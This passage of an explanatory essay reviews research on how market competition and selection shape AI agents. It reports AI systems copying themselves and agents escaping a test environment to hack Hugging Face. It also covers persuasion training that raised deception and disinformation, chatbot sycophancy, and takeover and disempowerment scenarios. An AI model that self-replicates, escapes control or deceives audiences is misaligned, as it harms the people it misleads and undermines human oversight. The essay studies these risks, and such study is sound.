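Once a model's weights are published, thousands of hobbyists, companies and criminals can modify it and pass it on, so it has no single breeder. To Müller and colleagues, this looks more like ecology than animal breeding. Boudry points out that dogs and crops also came from countless breeders with different aims, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AI will end up with the same bad trait. He is right that this selection isn't blind, but Alchian's argument doesn't require it to be. Even if each buyer knows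 exactly what she wants, the market as a whole can end up with a mix of agents that nobody chose.

In July 2026 *PNAS* published a short version of Boudry's criticism, along with a response. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that people will have to judge complex AI by its outward behavior, which makes rare but catastrophic failures hard to rule out. Suppose an agent does something disastrous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If copies of the agent then carry out 10 million tasks a day, they will cause about 100 disasters a day.

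Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders also judged animals by their observable traits until they could use genetics. That is true, but misjudging a model has wider effects than misjudging a single dog, because every copy of the model has the same flaw.

The reply also cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or broke into other computers and copied themselves there. Müller and colleagues say that this ability did not evolve but could make an ecosystem possible. A reader commenting on Boudry's essay mentioned a related incident from 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that agents can escape human control without generations of blind selection, but not that selection has begun, which would require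 escaped agents to keep making copies that differ in how well they survive.

An escaped agent would have to steal or buy computing power. If it bought the computing power with its own earnings, it would be an investor in the economists' sense, with no owner to withdraw money or shut it down. Blume and Easley's models would then describe it better than a comparison with dogs would.

Both sides want to prevent this. Müller and colleagues call for complete and centralized human control over the copying of AI systems, and Boudry supports a ban on releasing agents that copy themselves. He still expects some to escape eventually, and thinks the result would resemble the long, unresolved contest between computer viruses and antivirus software.

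They differ more over how much to sacrifice for safety. Müller and colleagues want governments to prepare for the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Boudry objects that excessive caution also does harm, citing countries that avoided nuclear power and had more deaths from air pollution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, raise a practical problem with any such rule. Regulators can't act on the difference between a breeder and an ecosystem until they can measure when an AI system has become able to evolve.

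### A market of twenty agents

Pilgrim and colleagues built small markets to test how selection affects AI agents. Each market had 20 agents that all ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent tried to solve the same arithmetic problem, such as (60,494 × 65,125) − (15,306 × 43,936). An agent received 100 units of currency for any answer, right or wrong.

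Every agent started with 1,000 units. In one market, a wrong answer brought a fine of 500 units, and tokens were free. In another, wrong answers brought no fine, but the agent paid 1 unit for every token it produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt and left the market. To replace it, the researchers' program picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had Claude rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation."

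Neither the agents nor the model that rewrote the prompts was told how the market worked or that agents could go bankrupt. The agents received no feedback and had no memory, so they could not learn or scheme. They were like the travelers in Alchian's example, who choose roads without knowing that only one has gas stations.

Repeatedly rewriting a prompt might change an agent's behavior even without selection, so Pilgrim and colleagues added a neutral condition with no money. Each round, the program removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of agents also picked at random. The researchers ran each condition ten times. The table gives the averages for the first and last rounds.

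| Condition | Correct answers | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% → 94% | 312 → 443 |
| Charge for tokens | 37% → 10% | 309 → 160 |
| Neutral | 38% → 67% | 310 → 383 |

Across all 1,751 agents, those that used more tokens tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of 0.82. Language models do better at arithmetic when they write out the steps, which uses more tokens. Late in the runs with fines, the surviving prompts included instructions such as "Double-check your calculations." Where tokens cost money, the surviving prompts included "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word."

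Selection may not explain all of the improvement under fines. Accuracy rose by 57 percentage points with fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, which had no selection, apparently because Claude tends to make prompts more elaborate when it rewrites them. With only ten runs, the neutral change could be due to chance. Final accuracy was still significantly higher with fines than in the neutral condition, though token use was not. The collapse to 10% is stronger evidence of selection, because rewriting alone seemed to push in the opposite direction.

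Selection was also harsher when tokens cost money. In eight of those ten runs, all the agents left at the end descended from just one of the original 20. On average, about five of the original agents still had descendants at the end of the runs with fines, and about seven did in the neutral condition.

Even so, the market that charged for tokens never became profitable. The average agent in the last round used 160 tokens and lost 60 units a round, so its starting money of 1,000 units would have run out after about 17 rounds. Each newcomer brought another 1,000 units, much as new day traders in Taiwan keep arriving with fresh savings. With fines, the average agent went from losing 215 units a round to earning 70.

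The three conditions happen to separate paid from unpaid service. With fines, accuracy was paid, because a correct answer saved the agent 500 units. When tokens cost money and errors didn't, accuracy was unpaid and used up the agent's money, and it nearly disappeared. In the neutral condition, accuracy was unpaid but cost the agents nothing, and it didn't decline.

People set the rules in all three conditions, so Boudry and Friederich could fairly call this domestication. But a breeder who selects for one trait can also get a harmful trait that comes with it. Here, the researchers put a price on tokens, and accuracy fell because it depended on using them. Nine in ten arithmetic answers were wrong, which no buyer would want.

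The agents were not selfish in the ordinary sense either, since they didn't know there was anything to gain. Pilgrim and colleagues note that the agents' behavior still resembles what Hendrycks calls selfishness. In a 2026 paper, *Selfishness Is Not the Reason Evolutionary AI Is Dangerous*, the philosophers Grant Ramsey and Juncheng Tao also attribute the danger to something other than selfishness.

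The experiment fits agents that compete as products better than agents that invest. An agent's profits only helped it into the top five, from which the program chose at random which to copy, so a rich agent did not get more copies in proportion to its wealth. A developer might similarly look at last month's results and copy one of the better designs. The agents also didn't trade, set prices or communicate with one another.

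Pilgrim and colleagues used only one model and one kind of problem, and another model might have evolved differently. In a 2024 experiment, Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes had agents play a game in which they could give to one another. The top-earning half of each generation survived and advised the newcomers. Over ten generations, cooperation and earnings rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but cooperation fell among those running on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so Vallinder and Hughes couldn't tell how much of this came from selection.

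The most artificial feature of the market that charged for tokens is that its buyers kept paying full price for wrong answers. If that market had also fined errors 500 units and charged only a tenth of a unit per token, the careful agents from the last round of the market with fines would have earned about 26 units a round, while the quick ones would have lost about 366. Buyers can easily check arithmetic, but Pilgrim and colleagues point out that in some kinds of work they can't check the result, or don't bother to.

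## Does competition for buyers favor AI that serves people?

Buyers who can check an AI agent's work have good reason to choose the agent that serves them best. Suppose two agents each charge $50 to prepare a tax return, and one finds $300 more in legal deductions. Customers who notice will switch to that agent, since finding deductions is part of what they pay for. The agent will then earn more, so its developer will run more copies of it, whether or not the developer cares about taxpayers.

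Boudry and Friederich make a broader version of this hopeful case with their comparison to dog breeding, which they apply even to ruthless markets. A related general result in economics is the first welfare theorem, under which competitive trade leads to a Pareto optimal outcome in ideal conditions.

One of those conditions is that buyers know what they are buying. The arithmetic agents in the earlier experiment became less accurate when they had to pay for tokens and their buyers paid for any answer, right or wrong.

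### Machines that build machines

AI systems already help build and train other AI systems. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) asked whether market prices can keep AI useful to people when this happens. In their model, machines turn electricity into output, which can become consumer goods or new machines. Each machine first builds a number of new machines, *h*, fixed by its software, and then turns any remaining output into consumer goods. It copies its software onto every machine it builds. People own the firms and the electricity and can unplug any machine, but they can't rewrite the software.

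These numbers fit the main features of the model but are not from the paper. Suppose 100 units of electricity are available each period, and every machine wears out after one period. If *M* machines share the electricity equally, they produce 400*M*/(*M* + 100) units of output. With 100 machines, output is 200 units. Half of it replaces the machines, and people consume the other half, the most the economy can sustain. With 300 machines, output is 300 units, and replacing the machines uses up all of it.

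In the efficient economy, each machine builds one replacement and makes one consumer good, so *h* is 1. The consumer good sells for $1, which pays for one unit of electricity. The firm sells the new machine for the price it paid for the old one and breaks even.

Now suppose a copying error creates some machines with an *h* of 1.5. With the same electricity, each builds 1.5 new machines on average and makes only half a consumer good.

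If buyers understand the software perfectly, machines with different software can sell at different prices. Suppose nobody will pay anything for machines with an *h* above 1. A firm that runs a faulty machine then earns 50 cents from consumer goods and spends $1 on electricity, so it does better to unplug the machine. The efficient economy is evolutionarily stable at these prices.

Transparency makes this outcome possible but doesn't guarantee it. If every machine sells for $1 regardless of its software, a firm with a faulty machine earns 50 cents from consumer goods and $1.50 from new machines. It has paid $1 for the machine and $1 for electricity, so it breaks even like everyone else. It has no reason to unplug the machine, and the faulty software spreads.

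If buyers can't tell machines apart, every machine must sell for the same price and get the same amount of electricity. Each faulty machine leaves one and a half copies of itself, while each efficient machine leaves one, so the efficient economy is unstable. Ely and Szentes prove that in the only stable outcome, machines build nothing but machines.

In the example, that outcome has 300 machines. Each gets a third of a unit of electricity, which is just enough to build one replacement, so no other software can spread faster. Software that built half a machine and half a consumer good would leave half a copy per generation and die out. People still own all the firms and all the electricity, but no consumer goods are made for them to buy.

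### How a small measurement error lets faulty machines spread

In the third version of the model, buyers can check machines, but only imperfectly. Before buying a new machine, they see a reading equal to the number of machines its parent built plus a random error between −*a* and *a*. An efficient machine builds one, so its reading lies between 1 − *a* and 1 + *a*. Buyers treat every reading in that range alike, because they expect all machines on the market to be efficient.

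Ely and Szentes prove that the efficient economy is unstable even if *a* is tiny. Suppose a faulty machine builds *h* machines, slightly more than one. Its reading stays in the normal range if the error is no more than 1 + *a* − *h*. Let *G*(*x*) be the probability that the error is at most *x*. In the worst case for the faulty software, buyers scrap all the copies whenever the reading is too high. The average number of copies that survive is then

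***h* × *G*(1 + *a* − *h*)**

This is a lower bound on how fast the faulty software spreads, because buyers might keep some of the suspicious machines. An efficient machine leaves exactly one copy, so the faulty software gains share if the bound is above 1.

When *h* is 1, the bound is exactly 1, because the error is never larger than *a*. As *h* increases, the bound changes at the rate

***G*(1 + *a* − *h*) − *h* × *g*(1 + *a* − *h*)**

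where *g* is the density of the error, a measure of how likely errors close to a given size are. Ely and Szentes assume that this density is continuous. Since errors larger than *a* never occur, the density must fade to zero as the error approaches *a*. At *h* = 1 the rate is therefore 1 − 0, or 1. Because the rate is positive, the bound rises above 1 for a machine that builds slightly more than one copy, and that machine's software spreads. The argument works for any *a* above zero.

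The paper doesn't calculate how fast this happens, so the figures below apply its bound to particular kinds of error. Suppose first that the density is a triangle, highest at zero and falling in a straight line to zero at −*a* and *a*. A machine that builds 1 + *d* copies then gives a suspicious reading with probability *d*²/(2*a*²), if *d* is at most *a*.

If *a* is 0.1, a machine that builds 1% too many copies gives a suspicious reading 0.5% of the time. It gains 1% and loses 0.5%, so its share grows by about 0.5% per generation. The table compares this case with others, including uniform errors, which are equally likely to take any value between −*a* and *a*.

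| Type of error | *a* | Extra copies | Chance of a suspicious reading | Surviving copies (bound) | Generations to double its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangular | 0.1 | 1% | 0.5% | 1.00495 | 140 |
| Triangular | 0.1 | 2% | 2% | 0.9996 | No growth proved |
| Triangular | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.005% | 1.00005 | 13,900 |
| Uniform | 0.1 | 1% | 5% | 0.9595 | No growth proved |
| Uniform | 0.01 | 0.01% | 0.5% | 0.9951 | No growth proved |

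The first and third rows show roughly the fastest growth that can be proved from the bound for triangular errors. Making the readings ten times more accurate slows the spread about a hundredfold, from 140 generations to 13,900. If a generation lasts a day, the spread takes about 38 years instead of less than five months. So the faulty software wins eventually however accurate the readings are, but accurate readings could delay that for a long time.

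Uniform errors change the result because their density drops abruptly to zero at the edge. Even a little overproduction then carries a substantial risk of a suspicious reading. The bound for a machine that builds 1 + *d* copies is (1 + *d*) × (1 − *d*/(2*a*)), which is above 1 only if *d* is less than 2*a* − 1. No positive *d* satisfies this when *a* is below 0.5, so the bound doesn't prove that the machine can invade. If buyers scrap every suspicious machine, the bound is the exact growth rate, and the efficient economy is stable. Ely and Szentes's assumption of a continuous density rules this case out.

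Their buyers are also much less suspicious than real buyers would be. If errors follow a bell curve, an efficient machine could in principle give any reading, so these buyers treat no reading as suspicious. A machine that built 50% too many copies would then spread as fast as if nobody checked, even if readings were almost never off by more than 1%.

Buyers could also keep records. Suppose errors follow a triangular distribution and buyers can trace each machine's ancestors. By the time the fastest-spreading software in the table had doubled its share, the average reading along one of its family lines would be nearly three standard errors too high. That is strong evidence of a fault, but buyers would have to follow the line through 140 or 13,900 generations to get it.

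The result depends most on machines copying their own software in a way people can't correct. If a developer installs a tested master copy on every new machine, an error that arises in one machine isn't passed on to others. Boudry and Friederich would call this keeping control of the breeding. But if developers use today's AI to write and train the next version, a bias might pass from one master copy to the next. Ely and Szentes also offer their self-copying machines as a simplified model of that process.

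### Rival AIs with different biases

In Ely and Szentes's model, faulty machines spread because buyers can't tell them from good ones. Competition works much better if users can judge each AI by how well they would do with its help. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) studies a user choosing among several AIs, none of which shares her goals. Each provider designs its AI to influence what she does, which economists would call a form of competitive persuasion.

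One of their examples is a doctor who uses AI models made by drug companies. Suppose there are two companies, and half of patients do better on one company's drug and half on the other's. A patient on the right drug scores 1, and a patient on the wrong one scores 0.8. Each company values an outcome at the patients' average score, plus 0.3 if all patients take its own drug or minus 0.3 if they all take its rival's.

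Suppose the doctor follows the first company's AI, which always recommends that company's drug. Patients average 0.9, so the first company's total is 1.2 and the second's is 0.6. If the second company then offers an honest AI, the doctor switches to it. Patients average 1 and half of them take each drug, so the second company's total rises to 1. The first company can't win the doctor back with a biased AI, so she gets honest advice even though neither company set out to give it.

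This works because the companies' biases cancel, so the average of their two totals always equals the patients' score, which is all the doctor cares about. More generally, some weighted average of the providers' scores comes closest to the user's own score. Let *ε* be the largest gap between the two over all possible outcomes, ignoring any constant difference. Collina and colleagues prove that if the user tests all the AIs and picks the best, she ends up at most 2*ε* worse off than with a perfectly aligned AI. If scores run from 0 to 1 and *ε* is 0.05, she loses at most 0.1.

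The proof starts from an equilibrium, in which no provider can gain by changing its AI, even to the perfectly aligned one. Switching to the aligned AI therefore can't raise the weighted average of the providers' scores. That average is almost the same as the user's own score, so she can't be much better off with the aligned AI either. Suitable weights have to exist, but she never has to work them out.

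Competition doesn't remove a bias that all the providers share. If both companies would rather sell a drug than see a patient recover through exercise, no average of their goals matches the doctor's, and *ε* is larger. Chatbot companies might share this kind of bias if they all earn more when people spend longer talking to their chatbots.

Collina and colleagues tested how well weighted averages of AI judgments match people's. In one test, a language model stood in for the user by scoring 1,000 moral scenarios as an ordinary person might. A hundred variants of the AI, made by rewording its instructions, scored the same scenarios. The best weighted combination had about half the squared error of the best single variant. When the target was real people's average ratings of movies, the error fell by more than 70%. The improvement for movies depended on the weights, because a simple average did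 worse than the best single variant.

They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys, and weighted combinations of the models again came closer than any single model. These tests measure the average squared gap, but the theorem uses the largest gap. A small average error could therefore hide a question on which every AI is badly wrong for a particular user.

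In simulated markets with up to six AIs, the user never did worse than the theorem predicts, and adding a second AI usually helped her considerably. But this user knows how well she would do with each AI and always makes the best use of it. Collina and colleagues call the analysis highly stylized. The providers in their model also care about what the user does even if she picks a rival's AI, and they don't grow or go bankrupt. The results show that competition can lead biased AI to serve users better, but not which AI would gain capital over time.

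*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many users. If providers can offer each user a different version, competition serves each user well under a condition similar to the original one. If everyone gets the same model, as when a developer publishes its weights, competition can fail to serve users well even when that condition holds. A provider may withhold information that would help every user because it dislikes what some of them would do with it. Adding one user with unusual goals can also undo guarantees that the others had.

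### Training AI to win over an audience

The doctor chooses the AI that advises her, but people often deal with an AI that someone else has chosen. A shop that buys a sales agent wants it to sell, and the agent may do so by misleading the shop's customers.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens to language models when training rewards them for winning over an audience. They instructed two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write truthful product pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Another language model played the customers, voters and readers, who chose between competing messages. One method trained the two models on the winning messages, and a second also trained them on the audience's written comments.

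The table gives the results of the second method with two simulated audiences, one described by short biographies and the other only by facts such as age and income. Gains are percentage points above 50%, the share of contests a trained model would win if it were no more persuasive than the untrained version. Changes in harm are relative to the untrained model's rate.

| Task and harm | Model | Gain, biographies | Change in harm | Gain, demographics | Change in harm |
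|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | +0.5 | +40% | +7.8 | +6% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | +5.9 | +14% | +7.1 | +47% |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | +3.0 | +27% | +4.9 | +8% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | +4.9 | +26% | +7.1 | +2% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | +7.5 | +189% | +5.7 | +77% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | +2.4 | −29% | +5.8 | −3% |

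Training made the models more persuasive in all twelve cases, and the measured harm rose in ten of them. Some of the falsehoods were small. One trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. Another changed a report of at least 78 deaths in a bombing to 80 deaths.

The two were only loosely related. Llama's social media posts became more popular while containing less disinformation, and Qwen's sales pitches became more deceptive for the first audience with almost no gain in sales. Populist rhetoric in campaign statements rose more consistently, by 6% to 25% depending on the model, the audience and the training method. El and Zou count this as a harm, although some voters may want it.

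El and Zou's summary of their paper makes the trade-off look neater than it was. It pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14% is also a relative increase, from about 2.3% of pitches to 2.6%, and the untrained model's rate varied from 1.8% to 2.5% between runs. The evidence from the second audience is stronger. The same model's rate rose from 2.4% to 3.6%, and every trained run had a higher rate than every untrained run.

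Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's pitch, choosing it in 520 of 925 comparisons (56%). The simulated customers couldn't inspect or return products, however, and El and Zou note that real customers who know more might punish made-up claims. A watch owner can see that a case isn't silicone, but a voter may never find out that a statistic was false.

El and Zou also found that protection against such training was patchy. OpenAI's system rejected their attempt to train one of its models on election material, but they met no comparable restriction on training a model to sell products or attract attention.

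People who choose an AI for their own use may be harder to exploit. Many researchers worry about sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, and some then discussed the decision with a chatbot.

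The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. But on average it moved people's decisions away from those leanings, apparently because it also raised points they had missed. Of 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted the opposite.

Making the chatbot more sycophantic weakened this effect and made it less popular. Participants found the chatbot less useful and enjoyable, and there was weaker evidence that they were less willing to use it again. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 54 other models from eight companies. On average these were about as sycophantic as the standard chatbot, with no clear trend toward more sycophancy.

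This is good evidence that customers don't always reward more flattery. They may still want some, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already flatter people about as much as people like. The experiment also involved short conversations about fairly impersonal decisions, and someone who talks to a chatbot every night about a failing marriage might choose differently.

### When people have less to spend

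Even well-informed buyers need money to reward the AI that serves them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose much of their influence as buyers without any AI trying to take it. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national income pays for labor. Companies produce coffee because people will buy it, and most people can buy it because they have jobs. If AI does those jobs better and more cheaply, the money that paid workers goes elsewhere, and households lose their main source of income.

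Labor's share of income has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through many earlier waves of automation. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to be different because it could also take over the new jobs that displaced workers would otherwise move into. Competition would make it hard for companies to limit their use of AI, since those that insisted on human workers or close human supervision would have higher costs and make slower decisions.

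People might lose influence over the economy while becoming richer. Suppose consumers account for 70% of spending, and their spending grows by 5% a year. The rest is spending by AI-run companies on their own operations, such as building data centers, and it grows by 10% a year. After 30 years, consumers spend more than four times as much as at the start, but their share of the total has fallen to 37%. After 50 years it is 19%. Most of the spending that AI developers could compete for would then come from AI-run companies.

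In a worse case, people could become poorer in absolute terms because they compete with AI for land, energy and raw materials. If this competition raised the price of electricity by 8% a year while people's incomes grew by 5%, after 30 years they could afford only 43% as much electricity as before. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that cheap entertainment might remain plentiful even as basic necessities became hard to afford.

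Kulveit and colleagues accept that people's incomes could keep rising as wages fell if most people owned shares in the companies that use AI, or if governments taxed AI profits and paid the money out. But if only a few people owned the companies, AI would mainly serve those few. Companies that reinvested everything would also outgrow equally profitable ones that paid dividends. The money that reached people could then shrink as a share of the economy, even if they owned every company.

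A company can gain by replacing workers even though companies as a group may have an interest in keeping their customers employed. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which demand falls as companies replace workers, because the workers have less to spend. Suppose ten equal companies sell to the same workers. One replaces an employee who earned $50,000, and that person then spends $20,000 less on the ten companies' products. The company saves the salary, minus the cost of the AI, but loses only about $2,000 in sales. The other nine lose the remaining $18,000, and each has the same reason to automate.

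How far people's share of income falls may depend on how fast companies adopt AI and how governments respond. In simulations in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), labor's share declines gradually if adoption is slow. If adoption is four times as fast and governments don't respond, the share falls toward zero, but an immediate and large fiscal response keeps it above 40%. These scenarios are not forecasts, and they are uncertain because AI's development is uncertain. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account for assuming that technical progress will continue without interruption.

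If people do lose purchasing power, they will be unable to pay for some of the services they now buy. For example, if an AI doctor's patient loses his job and can't pay, the AI's owner will earn more by selling the same computing time to a company, even if the patient knows exactly how good the treatment is.

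## What could keep AI agents that serve people at a cost from being displaced?

An AI doctor that kept treating patients who could no longer pay would have less to reinvest than its rivals. Researchers have suggested several ways for such an agent to keep its place in the market. It could put off its giving until it is rich, or join other agents in refusing to trade with selfish ones. People could also do more to help the AI systems that have helped them.

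### Giving later instead of now

Money an agent saves to give away later grows as fast as money a selfish rival saves for itself. Suppose two agents each start with $100 and earn 5% a year. One gives away 1% of its wealth at the end of every year. After a century it has given away about $1,250 and has about $4,800 left. The other gives nothing for a century and ends up with about $13,150, so it can then give away about $8,300 and still be as rich as the first.

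In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes a general version of this idea. Suppose people control 99% of the world's resources, and an AI whose goals conflict with theirs controls the other 1%. People could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the AI, and each group could have its own AI system copy whatever the hostile AI does to gain wealth, but keep the gains for the group. By symmetry, each group should end up with as much as the hostile AI, so people would keep 99% of the total.

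The argument, which Christiano credits to Jessica Taylor, assumes that people can match any strategy the AI might use to gain long-run influence. Christiano calls this the strategy-stealing assumption. People don't need to know yet what they want to do with their influence, as long as they can decide later.

Delaying help does not benefit people who need it now. If an AI doctor could find a patient's tumor this year, a large gift in the next century would do nothing for that patient.

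Most people also want to spend some of their money on themselves. Christiano notes that if the AI devotes all its resources to gaining influence and people devote only a tenth of theirs, the AI could end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. He regards this as a one-time loss, because the tenth that people set aside could then grow as fast as the AI's wealth. That is true if they never spend any of it, but if they keep spending from it, their share of the wealth will keep shrinking, as Ana's did when she forecast better than Ben but spent more.

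The agent also has to start giving eventually, and once it does, it will steadily lose wealth relative to equally skilled rivals that give nothing, however rich it was at the start. Delay therefore works best if competition has ended before the giving starts, for example because the competitors have permanently settled who owns what.

In the meantime, competition doesn't preserve the intention to give, because an agent that plans to give in a century grows at the same rate as one that plans to keep everything. Similarly, the two firms that charged $12 under different pricing rules earned the same profit. If 1% of copies with the intention lost it in each generation and none regained it, about 37% would still have it after 100 generations.

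Some strategies are also impossible or unacceptable for a generous agent to copy. A group that controls 1% of the world's resources might threaten to destroy everything unless it gets half. The majority can't credibly make the same threat because it wants the world to survive. An AI that doesn't care about people could threaten to release a plague, while an agent that serves people has to protect them.

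The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses more such cases in *Can goodness compete?*, a talk he gave in July 2025. A rival may succeed by lying and cheating or by causing suffering. It may also save time by never asking whether its actions are good. Carlsmith considers the hardest case to be a "locust-like" agent, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn most of a galaxy's resources to reach the next galaxy 1% sooner. An agent that wants to use those resources later can't copy this strategy, because most of them would be gone.

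Carlsmith distinguishes this problem from a race that everyone would like to stop. Two countries in an arms race would both rather have smaller arsenals, so they can gain by agreeing to limits. A locust-like agent has no reason to agree, because its goal is to burn resources.

It is unclear how much of an advantage such agents would have. One commenter on Carlsmith's talk thought defense had about an 80% chance of being easier than attack in space, so that fast-growing agents couldn't easily seize what others already held. Carlsmith is less confident, and thinks the best futures would require people to restrict competition a good deal, at least by keeping locust-like agents from becoming powerful. But an authority strong enough to do this everywhere might become tyrannical or end growth and discovery.

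Christiano lists eleven ways the strategy-stealing assumption could fail but still calls it "a good enough approximation" for thinking about the risks from AI. He also points out that a majority can stop a minority from doing harm without copying its strategy. His argument gives people some reason to hope they can keep their wealth. It offers much less hope for unpaid service, because an agent that provides it can keep up with its rivals only by stopping.

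### Trading only with agents that share

Agents that share now might survive if selfish agents need them as trading partners. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) studies this possibility with a farming game. Half the farms grow barley and half grow hops, and it takes one of each to make beer. Each round, the farms pair off at random, and either farm in a pair can refuse to trade. If they trade, each farm sends some of its beer to people and invests the rest in expansion. Some farms close every round, and the others compete to replace them with new farms. A farm that invests more wins more of the new farms, which inherit its principles.

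Ely and Szentes relied on human buyers to weed out faulty machines, but people have no control over these farms once the game begins. The farms can still police one another, because each can read the other's principles before deciding whether to trade.

If every farm sends half its beer to people and trades with anyone, a farm that keeps all its beer can invest twice as much as the others, and its descendants soon take over.

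The sharing farms could refuse to trade with farms that don't share, which would leave a lone selfish farm with no partners. But nobody checks whom a sharing farm trades with, so one that trades with anyone does just as well as one that refuses selfish farms. Sharing farms that trade with anyone can therefore become common by chance, and selfish farms can then trade with them.

Adding a rule against trading with lenient farms leaves the same problem, because nobody enforces the new rule. However many such rules the farms add, they can drop the last one without losing anything, then the one before it, and so on. Chassang proves that a population of selfish farms is evolutionarily stable, but that no finite chain of such rules is.

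A rule that refers to itself avoids this unraveling. Suppose each farm shares and trades only with farms whose principles, including this rule, are at least as strict as its own. A farm that weakens any of its principles then loses its partners.

Such strict farms can resist a small invasion. Suppose they send half their beer to people and 20% of all farms are selfish. Selfish farms can trade only with each other, so they find a partner 20% of the time. They then invest all their beer, which gives them an average investment of 20%. Strict farms find a partner 80% of the time and invest half their beer, which gives them an average of 40%, so they expand and the selfish farms decline. But if 40% of the farms are selfish, the selfish farms invest 40% on average and the strict ones only 30%. Selfish farms gain the advantage once they make up more than a third of all farms, so they can take over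 while they are still a minority.

This matters if new selfish farms keep appearing. In a population of ten, a single selfish farm has a 2.6% chance of eventually taking over from nine strict ones. A single strict farm among nine selfish ones has only a 0.005% chance. Suppose changes in principles are very rare and equally likely in both directions. If *s* is the fraction of beer that strict farms send to people and *N* is the number of farms, then

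**long-run share of strict farms = (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1) ÷ (1 + (1 − *s*)^(*N* − 1))**

This share is 0.2% when there are ten farms and the strict ones send people half their beer. It would be about 28% if they sent only a tenth. Chassang thinks assuming equal rates of change is probably too optimistic, because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it after it is lost.

The formula doesn't show how long a takeover takes. With 100 farms, the long-run share of strict farms is practically zero, but a single selfish farm's chance of taking over is only about one in 270 quadrillion. A large population of strict farms could therefore last an extremely long time if farms changed one at a time, but it is in much more danger if many change at once.

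### A hundred AI-run farms

Chassang also tested the rules in a simulation of 100 farms, with OpenAI's model gpt-6-luna making every decision. Each farm's only memory was a list of up to ten written principles, so the list had to record which seeds grew well as well as any promise to share. Every round, 40 farms were replaced. Each farm also had a 25% chance of having one of its ten slots rewritten from scratch, and then the model revised the whole list based on the farm's latest results.

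All the farms in a run started with the same principles, including one to send people at least half their beer. Chassang ran each version ten times for 100 rounds. The table gives averages over whole runs.

| Trading rule at the start | Beer sent to people | Units sent to people | Units produced | Trades completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade with anyone | 13.9% | 2,371 | 17,016 | 99% |
| Refuse farms that don't share | 21.6% | 3,412 | 15,787 | 92% |
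| Also refuse farms with weaker trading rules | 26.7% | 3,472 | 13,034 | 76% |

The strictest rule preserved sharing best, but farms refused so many trades under it that people got hardly any more beer than under the simpler rule. In the last 20 rounds, people received about 6% of the beer on average across the three versions. In most farms, promises to people weakened, became conditional, or were replaced by notes about seeds and growth, without a sudden turn to selfishness.

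The simulation had no condition without selection, so it can't show how much of this decline selection caused. Random rewriting alone could explain a lot of it, since it gave each farm a 2.5% chance of losing its sharing principle each round. Without selection, if farms shared half their beer until they lost the principle and nothing afterward, people would receive about 18% of the beer over the whole run and 5% in the last 20 rounds. Compared with this rough estimate, farms that traded with anyone shared less and the stricter farms shared more, as the theory predicts. But the low level of sharing at the end is weak evidence that selection reduced sharing among the strict farms.

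### Sharing only from a position of strength

Strict farms lose population share fastest when they are in the minority, because they give away beer and also have few partners. Chassang therefore considers farms that change their behavior as they become more common. While they make up less than half the population, they trade with everyone and send people nothing. Once they pass half, they trade only with one another. They start sending beer to people only when they are a large majority.

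If they will eventually share half their beer, that majority must be at least two-thirds. At exactly two-thirds, they find a partner twice as often as selfish farms, so they can give away half their beer and still invest as much. They never grow more slowly than selfish farms, whatever their share of the population. Chassang proves that if changes are rare and equally likely in both directions, the whole population follows this rule at least half the time in the long run.

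The simulated version was a little more generous. Farms sent people at least half their beer if their partner promised to share, and 30% otherwise. They applied all their trading restrictions only if people had received more than 40% of the beer in the previous round. People got 33.0% of the beer over the whole run, or 4,334 units, about a quarter more than under either of the other rules that restricted trade. With only ten runs each, a difference this large would arise by chance about one time in 20. Runs with another model, Qwen3-8B, ranked the rules in the same order. Sharing still declined over time.

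The rule protects the farms better than it protects people. In the version Chassang proves stable, people receive nothing while selfish farms are common, so they could starve before the other farms regain their majority.

All the rules that restrict trade depend on agents being able to see one another's principles, just as people in the earlier examples gained because others could see what they cared about. A farm that displayed strict principles but kept all its beer would have plenty of partners and invest twice as much as they did. Chassang points out that Anthropic publishes many details of the principles it gives its Claude models, but that outsiders would find it hard to check whether a model applies them in every decision. Agents could instead judge one another by past conduct if they had reliable records of it.

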